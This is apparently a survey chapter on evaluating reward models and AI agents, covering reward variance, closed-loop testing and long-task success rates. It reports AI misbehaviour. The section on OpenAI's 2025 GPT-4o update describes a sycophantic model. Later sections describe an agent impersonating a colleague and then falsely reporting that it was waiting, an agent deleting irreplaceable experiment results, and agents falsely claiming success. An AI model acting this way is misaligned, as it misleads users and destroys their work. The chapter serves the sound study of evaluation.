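A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below, and the change grows with the difference. If the answers a policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with the *reward variance*, the variance of the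 scores over answers that the policy writes.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often and a fourth almost never.

| Answer | Chance that the policy writes it | True quality | Score, reward model 1 | Score, reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Poor | 1/3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

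Reward model 1 orders all six pairs of answers correctly. Reward model 2 puts the poor answer above the mediocre one, so it gets five of the six right. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, its average quality initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where q is the true quality, r the score, and the bars mark averages over the policy's answers. The rate is 0.0022 with reward model 1 and 0.033 with reward model 2, so the less accurate one improves the policy 15 times as fast. Both use the full range from 0 to 1, but reward model 1 uses nearly all of it to separate gibberish from everything else. (Some algorithms divide the scores by their spread among the answers to one prompt. With that step, reward model 1 would be the faster one here.)

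Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger.

An experiment tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and six reward models. A separate, strong reward model supplied the true scores. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. The sixth was made by compressing the true scores without changing their order, so it ranked answers perfectly but its scores had low variance. All six reward models used the same starting policy, prompts, and score scale, and each was used to train three policies.

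After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Accuracy on the policy's own answers ranks the other five exactly as variance does, so this experiment cannot show which of the two mattered for ordinary reward models. Variance also has more to do with how fast the true score rises than with where it ends up. With long enough training on an imperfect reward model, the true score leveled off sooner than it did with the true reward, and it could fall.

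In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several different policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies. A leaderboard that ranks reward models but ignores the policy therefore cannot be right for every policy.

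### Good for selection, insufficient for training

Best-of-n sampling uses only the top-scoring answer, so the distances between scores have no effect. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting. This fits Malik and colleagues' comparison of RewardBench 2 scores with results in both uses. For best-of-n, one 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average score of the answers it picked was 0.87. The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be among the top few.

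Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, using the same starting policy and training prompts each time. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores generally produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, averaging around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they came from a different base model or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own model, rather than use that reward model directly. They reported only the best checkpoint of each training run, so their results do not show which policies got worse with further training.

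Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relationship. They trained four policies against each of 13 reward models, three times each, on the same prompts. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true score was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative. Their reward models differed in many ways at once, unlike the ten that Wen and colleagues made from one recipe. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

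Accuracy predicts poorly partly because it counts every misranking equally. If a bad answer outscores a good one but scores below the policy's average, training will generally still make the bad answer rarer. Shang and colleagues therefore changed the measure to ignore such errors, which requires knowing the policy's average score. The new measure usually predicted better than accuracy, though still not well.

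Some reward model errors provably help training. A policy that often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones can get stuck on the mediocre ones if they earn a decent reward, so scoring mediocre answers too low can speed up learning. In one experiment, each answer had to satisfy two instructions, one much easier than the other. The policy learned only the easier instruction when satisfying one earned half the reward, but it learned both when only satisfying both earned a reward.

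Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal with language-model judges that pick the better of two stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered at once. But when judge and policy were matched in size, policies trained with reasoning judges had a lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average difference was 126 points on a chess-style scale, enough for the better policy to win about two in three head-to-head contests. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that was 82.3 percent accurate produced a worse policy than training with an earlier version of the judge that was 79.2 percent accurate.

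The gold judge that produced these ratings also answered without reasoning, so it may have similar preferences to the judges that did better. In 80 comparisons, a different judge preferred stories from the policies trained by the quick judges only 42 times, which is consistent with no difference.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdicts

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and advice, and the other lectures about the physiology of anxiety. A judge picks the sympathetic answer because it contains a bulleted list. The benchmark counts this as correct, but a policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists.

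Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The training reward rose in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

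The researchers defined a *fidelity score*, the share of cases in which a judge's verdict and reasons are both right. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and checked whether the judge's reasons matched them. The researchers used each of seven judges to train the same policy. Across the seven judges, the trained policy's average on eight tests correlated at 0.366 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.947 with its fidelity score.

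The correlations are based on only seven data points, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. The table shows them with and without RRM-32B, and those without it are calculated from the scores that Lai and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, all seven | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
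| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Frick and colleagues' preference test | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With RRM-32B excluded, accuracy predicts the trained model's behavior fairly well, and the fidelity score predicts it only somewhat better. Checking the judges' reasons therefore helped mainly by exposing RRM-32B, which ruined the policy trained with it. That is a valuable result for a test that takes little compute, but it has happened only once here.

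Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are correct can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Lai and colleagues also trained a judge that was rewarded only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. The policy trained with that judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

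Closed-loop checks like this are still not universal. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains judges to give better reasons, but its main evidence is accuracy on seven fixed benchmarks. Another approach is to match the benchmark more closely to the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers, only one of which fits a particular user's wishes. Ma, Gao and colleagues report that scores on it predict the results of both best-of-n and PPO better than scores on earlier personalization benchmarks do.

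### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after good results in offline tests and a live trial. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

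OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

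Changes to a reward can each pass a test alone but fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery, and two new signals each add 0.6. With only one of the new signals, flattery still lowers the total reward by 0.4 points, so training discourages it. With both, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because of the users' positive response. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its system prompt to limit the damage.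 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a closed-loop evaluation, since real people and the model responded to each other, but a closed-loop test can still measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which mostly show whether people like the answers now. Someone may enjoy hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ratings were also part of the new training reward, so a test that counts them partly scores the model on what it was trained to obtain.

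An open-loop test that measured flattery directly might have done better. Evaluators could have written a few hundred messages in which people describe bad plans, then counted how often the old and new models endorsed those plans. Flattery can be detected this way because it is visible in single replies, but emotional reliance, which OpenAI also mentions as a concern, develops over many conversations and requires a closed-loop test.

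This is the company's own account. It gives no figures from the A/B test and does not establish how much each change contributed.

In response, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI said it would also change how it uses feedback in training, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

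### What a closed-loop test of a reward model needs

A closed-loop test should start from the policy that developers intend to use, or a closely related one, because a reward model that works well with one policy may fail with another. Since each run is expensive, developers can first use a benchmark to eliminate the weakest reward models. Malik and colleagues found benchmark scores informative for PPO at this low end of the range.

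The developers should then train at several optimization strengths. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, loosening the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from below 400 to above 1,100, so a test at the tightest setting would have missed most of what training with that judge could achieve. The length of training matters too. With a reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, but the largest peaked around step 130 and then declined, so a test that ended at step 130 would have shown the largest policy at its best and missed its later decline.

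Judges that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family, should score the policies' answers, and people should check a sample. A few dozen comparisons are too few. In Raychev and colleagues' second comparison, the policy won 42 times out of 80, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 42 to 63 percent for the win rate. Narrowing such an interval to 5 points on either side takes about 400 comparisons. Someone should also read many answers together. In one run, 94 percent of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line, which a judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect.

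Developers can then plot the training reward and the independent score against the number of training steps. The two are usually on different scales, so the distance between the curves means little. The important point is where the independent score starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising, which is the peak of the overoptimization curves in the previous section. The drop in the independent score from this peak to the end of training shows how much is lost by training past it. In Raychev and colleagues' eight comparisons, the drop averaged 60 rating points with the quick judges and 130 with the reasoning judges.

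Changes that will ship together also need to be tested together. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 training runs. Training one policy with all five changes, and five more that each leave out one, would take only six. In the flattery example, the full version would flatter and neither version with one signal removed would, which would show that the combination causes the problem.

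## From the accuracy of single steps to the success of long agent tasks

An AI agent is a language model that acts, reads the result and acts again. For example, it might change a line of code, run the program's tests and use their output to decide what to do next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the agent from its *harness*, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

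One way to test an agent with little compute is to show it the correct history of a task up to some point and check its next step. This open-loop test measures accuracy per step, and developers have to estimate from it how likely the agent is to complete a task of several hundred steps.

### The simplest model

Suppose that every step succeeds with probability p and that the task succeeds only if all N steps do. Then

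$$P(\text{success}) = p^N, \qquad H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

where $H_s$ is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s. With p = 0.99, it falls below one half at 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 at about 693. (The imitator that could never recover from a mistake followed the same formula.) Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that progress can therefore look slower than it is. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly shows on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

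The model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never recovers from one. If errors are not independent or not equally likely, the true success rate can be higher or lower than the model predicts. In a 100-step task with an average of one wrong step per run, 37 percent of runs contain no errors if errors are independent. If errors come in bursts of ten, only about one run in ten contains any, so about 90 percent succeed. But if accuracy is 99 percent in the first 50 steps and 97 percent in the last 50, only 13 percent of runs succeed, while extrapolating from a test of just the first 50 steps would give 37 percent.

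An agent's ability to repair its mistakes can matter as much as its accuracy. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes will complete about as many steps before an unrepaired mistake as one that gets 99.9 percent right and repairs none. The formula can also overestimate success, because an agent may take only reasonable steps and still run out of time or fail to reach a solution.

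### A model's reaction to its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that a model could fail only through mistakes in execution. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would not reach that failure rate until turn 69.

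Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors in the sum cannot explain the fall. The growing length of the conversation might explain it. The mistakes in the conversation might also contribute, because language models learn to continue a text the way it began.

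To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. Accuracy did drop in smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. An ordinary step test can't detect it, because the history is always correct. The test with planted errors is still open-loop, but the errors serve the same purpose as the sideways camera images in the steering experiments.

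The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. This keeps earlier mistakes from causing new ones but does not correct them. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total is marked correct on that turn but still reports the wrong sum at the end.

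The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Both models are now old, and how well a model adds numbers is a poor guide to what agents can do with real work.

### How far agents get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests agents on software tasks that people have also attempted. An agent's *50 percent time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. It was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then the agents could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3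 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Agents did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

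The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

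### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

We can infer little about an agent's success on shorter or longer tasks from its 50 percent horizon unless we know how its *hazard rate* changes during a task. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute, with minutes counted in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve and is simpler. This is the p^N model with minutes in place of steps. Every agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, while METR had measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed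 and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

in which S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, λ sets the scale, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the people who attempted the tasks had a k of about 0.37.

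The table shows what this means for a hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours.

| Hazard rate | Success on 24-hour tasks | Success on 48-hour tasks | Longest tasks with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 35% | 20% | 37 seconds |
| Constant (k = 1) | 25% | 6% | 10 minutes |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 14% | 0.4% | 43 minutes |

The two curves differ most when high reliability is required. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

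A decline in accuracy per step during a run does not rule out a falling hazard. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly small or older models on synthetic tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. Average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. This average includes steps after a first error, and the agents rarely recovered, so accuracy would have fallen even if the risk of a first error had stayed the same.

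Mittal's success rates on tasks of different lengths are more informative. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting them one after another. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 percent of the time with 8 links. If its success rate per link were constant, it would have succeeded about 76 percent of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13 percent of the time. These figures are rough because there appear to have been only 15 trials per length, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

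Mittal also tested whether the length of the conversation caused the decline. Success fell faster with the number of steps when the model was given only a summary of the current state and its most recent turns. Giving it all the steps in a single prompt changed the rate of decline little. The number of dependent steps therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of text, at least for these models.

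### Why tasks of different length cannot settle the question

METR's curve compares different tasks, whereas a hazard rate describes the risk of failure within one run. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 2 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 0.2 percent. The average success rate is then 44 percent for two-hour tasks and 31 percent for four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, the four-hour rate would be 44 percent squared, or about 19 percent. The risk seems to decline as a task goes on, although it is constant in every run, because nearly all the hard tasks fail within two hours and almost all later successes come from the easy ones.

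Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 can arise from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or even rising ones. If tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulties, the fitted k sets only a lower limit on the k within tasks. Better data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve.

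Running each task more than once does help. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed is 31 percent, the same as the chance that one run of a four-hour task succeeds. This is no coincidence, since with a constant rate two runs of two hours carry the same total risk as one run of four. In Zhao's model, the general relation is

$$P(\text{two runs of length } t \text{ both succeed}) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

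If pairs of runs succeed more often than single runs of twice the length, then k is above 1 and the hazard rises.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of customer-service tasks in a single attempt and 25 percent in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 2 percent in all eight.

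Zhao applied the relation to two sets of METR's runs and found no sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the most capable models in the data, the hazard often appeared to rise. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the confidence intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five such models in the older set and for three of five in the newer set. But these results depend on the choice of tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten most capable models in the newer set showed a clear rise.

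A further assumption is that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task has only one length. Zhao therefore built chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next, and the 24-step version of each chain is the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

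Much of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A long task can therefore have a lower success rate partly because its early steps are harder. METR's data cannot separate this from a risk that grows during the run. For the same reason, a step test on short tasks can overestimate accuracy on the same steps in a long task.

Zhao could also compare the two halves of the same run, which requires no assumption about tasks of different lengths. In the 48-step task, the share of runs with no mistakes was about 50 percentage points below the lowest value that a constant or falling rate would allow. So the hazard rose on at least some chains. Self-conditioning can hardly be the reason, because these figures count only the first wrong result in each run. But this evidence comes from two small models doing arithmetic, and it is unknown whether the hazard rises or falls when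 a current agent works on software for a day.

### After the first mistake

These curves all treat failure as a single event, but an agent may notice and repair a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do after a mistake, using 2,518 runs on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the first decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. The agents still solved the task in only 30.5 percent of the runs with such a mistake. In 38.5 percent they never noticed it. When they did notice, an error message had usually alerted them.

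In software engineering, 3.0 percent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 percent of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Some of this difference may come from hard tasks, in which any step is more likely to be wrong. Returning to correct steps may also do little to save a run. In computer use, 42 percent of wrong steps were followed by a correct one, but the damage often remained. Across both kinds of task, 84.1 percent of failed runs ended on a step that was correct in itself. Scoring only the individual steps would reveal few mistakes in many of these runs.

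Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76 percent of their mistakes but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. At an error rate of 3 percent, p^N would predict a success rate of only about 43 percent for an average run of 28 steps. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had little feedback on whether a repair had worked, and they solved the task only 19 percent of the time. The difference in error rates seems too small to explain this gap, which suggests that undetected and unrepaired first mistakes mattered more than how often agents erred. However, the tasks and some of the models also differed, so the comparison is not controlled. About 43 percent of failed runs also contained no single decisive mistake, so better recovery from first mistakes would not have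 saved them.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using the language model Claude to read and annotate the runs. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31 percent of all the runs, but no response removed the error. This last result is only weak evidence of how often recovery works, because the study included only failed runs.

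They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A test of single steps would probably count most of those turns as correct, since waiting is reasonable after asking a question.

### Testing agents on long tasks

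A test has to let the agent complete whole tasks as long as those it will face in use, with the same harness and feedback. Zhao recommends also recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance, and giving some tasks in a short and a long version with the same beginning. Evaluators can then tell whether an agent fails on long tasks because the risk grows as it works or because the early steps are already harder.

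Each task needs several runs, because one run per task can't distinguish an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks from one that has a 50 percent chance of completing each task. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails in at most 1 percent of runs takes about 300 runs without a failure. The table of hazard rates shows why evaluators should not infer such a failure rate from the 50 percent horizon instead.

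Evaluators should also plant errors. They can stop a run partway, make a wrong change to a file or setting, add that action to the agent's history and let the run continue. Comparing this run with an untouched copy continued from the same point, as in Goyal's paired robot runs, shows how much of any later failure the error caused. The comparison separates the effect of a mistake from the difficulty of the task, which Rahman and colleagues' figures mix together. Evaluators also don't have to search for the first mistake, which the best of six leading language models located in less than a third of runs. The error must change the environment and not just the agent's history, or the agent will have nothing to repair. Planted errors may be easier to notice than the agent's own, so some tests should restart the agent just after a mistake it made in an earlier run.

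Evaluators need to score recovery separately for agents, as they do for imitators, and an agent's recovery may depend on feedback that it won't always have. Suppose that one agent makes a serious mistake in 20 percent of runs and never recovers, while another makes a serious mistake in two thirds of runs but recovers in 70 percent of those. Both succeed 80 percent of the time. If the second agent relies on failing tests to find its mistakes, its success rate could drop to 33 percent on work that has no tests, while the first agent's would stay at 80. Evaluators should therefore measure recovery with and without such feedback, and record separately whether the agent noticed the error, whether it undid the damage and whether it finished the task.

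Evaluators should also check what the agent did along the way. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Three quarters of these were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved. One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of experiment results that had taken weeks to compute, and still passed.

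## Testing agents on recorded runs, in live environments and in groups

Researchers who build agents for websites have long relied on the step test from the previous section. *Mind2Web* (2023) supplied a widely used dataset for this test, consisting of recordings of people doing tasks on real websites. The agent receives the task, the current page and the earlier actions, and must name a page element and an operation, such as clicking or typing. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) explains that the benchmark scores each step independently and always supplies the recorded person's earlier actions. A step is right only if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task is right only if all its steps are. Language models rarely got a whole task right in 2023, so *AgentBench* (2023) used the step score as its main measure for web browsing.

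### How a single recorded path misjudges an agent

Suppose the task is to open the page of the best-rated hotel in Leeds, England, for under $100 a night. The recorded person typed "Leeds", picked "Leeds, England" from the suggestions, filtered by price, sorted by rating and opened the first result. An agent picks Leeds, Alabama, but otherwise does what the person did. When tested on the recording, it gets four of the five steps right, because the recording continues with the English hotels whatever the agent chose. On the live site, it would open the page of a hotel in Alabama and fail the task.

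A second agent sorts by rating before it filters by price. The test counts its third action as wrong, then shows it the filtered list, which it sorts as the person did. It gets four of five steps right, so it scores 80 percent on steps and zero on tasks, like the first agent, but it would complete the task on the live site. The recording therefore makes the first agent look better than it is and the second look worse.

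*GUI-Libra* (2026) puts both errors into one inequality. Let M be the agent's step score on the recordings and η the average probability that it chooses a valid action other than the recorded one. Let C be the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the agent's own runs than in the recordings. If a run of at most H steps can fail only through an invalid action, the probability J that the agent completes the task satisfies

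$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

The term in brackets is the rate of truly invalid actions on recorded pages. Multiplying by C accounts for the agent reaching different pages when it acts by itself, and multiplying by H adds up the risk over the run. In the hotel example, M is 0.8 for both agents, but η is 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the term in brackets is 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. The usual step score provides only M. The inequality also holds only if every page the agent reaches occurs somewhere in the recordings. Neither agent in the example meets this condition, because the recording contains no hotels in Alabama and no unfiltered list sorted by rating.

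A step often has valid actions other than the recorded one. *MobiBench* (2025) counted an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in phone tasks. An agent that chose at random among three valid actions at every step would score 33 percent without making a mistake. *ScribeAgent* (2024) found that Mind2Web's scoring marked an agent wrong for choosing a different element with the same function, and that allowing for such limitations raised its scores by an average of 8 percent. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces the problem by merging several people's recordings of a task into a graph, so an agent can take any of the recorded routes. But the graph still can't show what would have happened after a mistake nobody recorded.

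### The first live comparisons

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) revisited Mind2Web tasks on the live websites about a year after the dataset's release. Of the 780 tasks they selected, 96 no longer worked. For 542 others, they defined milestones that any successful route must pass, such as reaching a certain page, so agents could get credit for unrecorded routes. They then tested three agents on 40 tasks, both on the recordings and live.

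| Agent | Steps right, recordings | Milestones reached, live | Tasks completed, recordings | Tasks completed, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

MindAct, which its developers had trained on Mind2Web recordings, came first on the recordings and last on the live sites. The reversal in milestones is large, though only one task separates the agents in the last column. Besides closing the loop, the live test used websites that had changed since MindAct's training and gave credit for alternative routes, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

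A year later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that 47 percent of a sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks had become invalid or had outdated recordings. They assembled 300 working tasks on 136 live websites and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61 percent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 56 percent, and four other agents about 30 percent each.

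One of those four, Browser Use, had a reported success rate of nearly 90 percent on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the drop to 30 percent on the new benchmark was not caused by a change from open-loop to closed-loop testing. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51 percent of a sample of them, compared with 22 percent on the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to count agents' false reports of success as successes.

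### Current agents on recordings and live

These agents are now old, but newer comparisons are also mixed. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two web agents that got between 41 and 50 percent of steps right on Mind2Web recordings and completed 12.5 and 13.6 percent of 174 tasks on WebArena, which runs working copies of websites. They then gave each agent an add-on that reads the next action directly from the model's internal state when it is confident enough. The change in step score ranged from −0.2 to +3.1 points, depending on the agent and the test set, and WebArena success rose by 1.3 and 1.0 points. When they trained the add-on and the model together, the model's own results fell on both tests.

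The recordings therefore predicted the direction of these changes on WebArena fairly well. They were less accurate for MiniWoB++, a live benchmark of simpler web tasks, where the add-on lowered success by 0.8 and 1.9 points. One point on WebArena is fewer than two tasks, so some of the agreement there may be luck.

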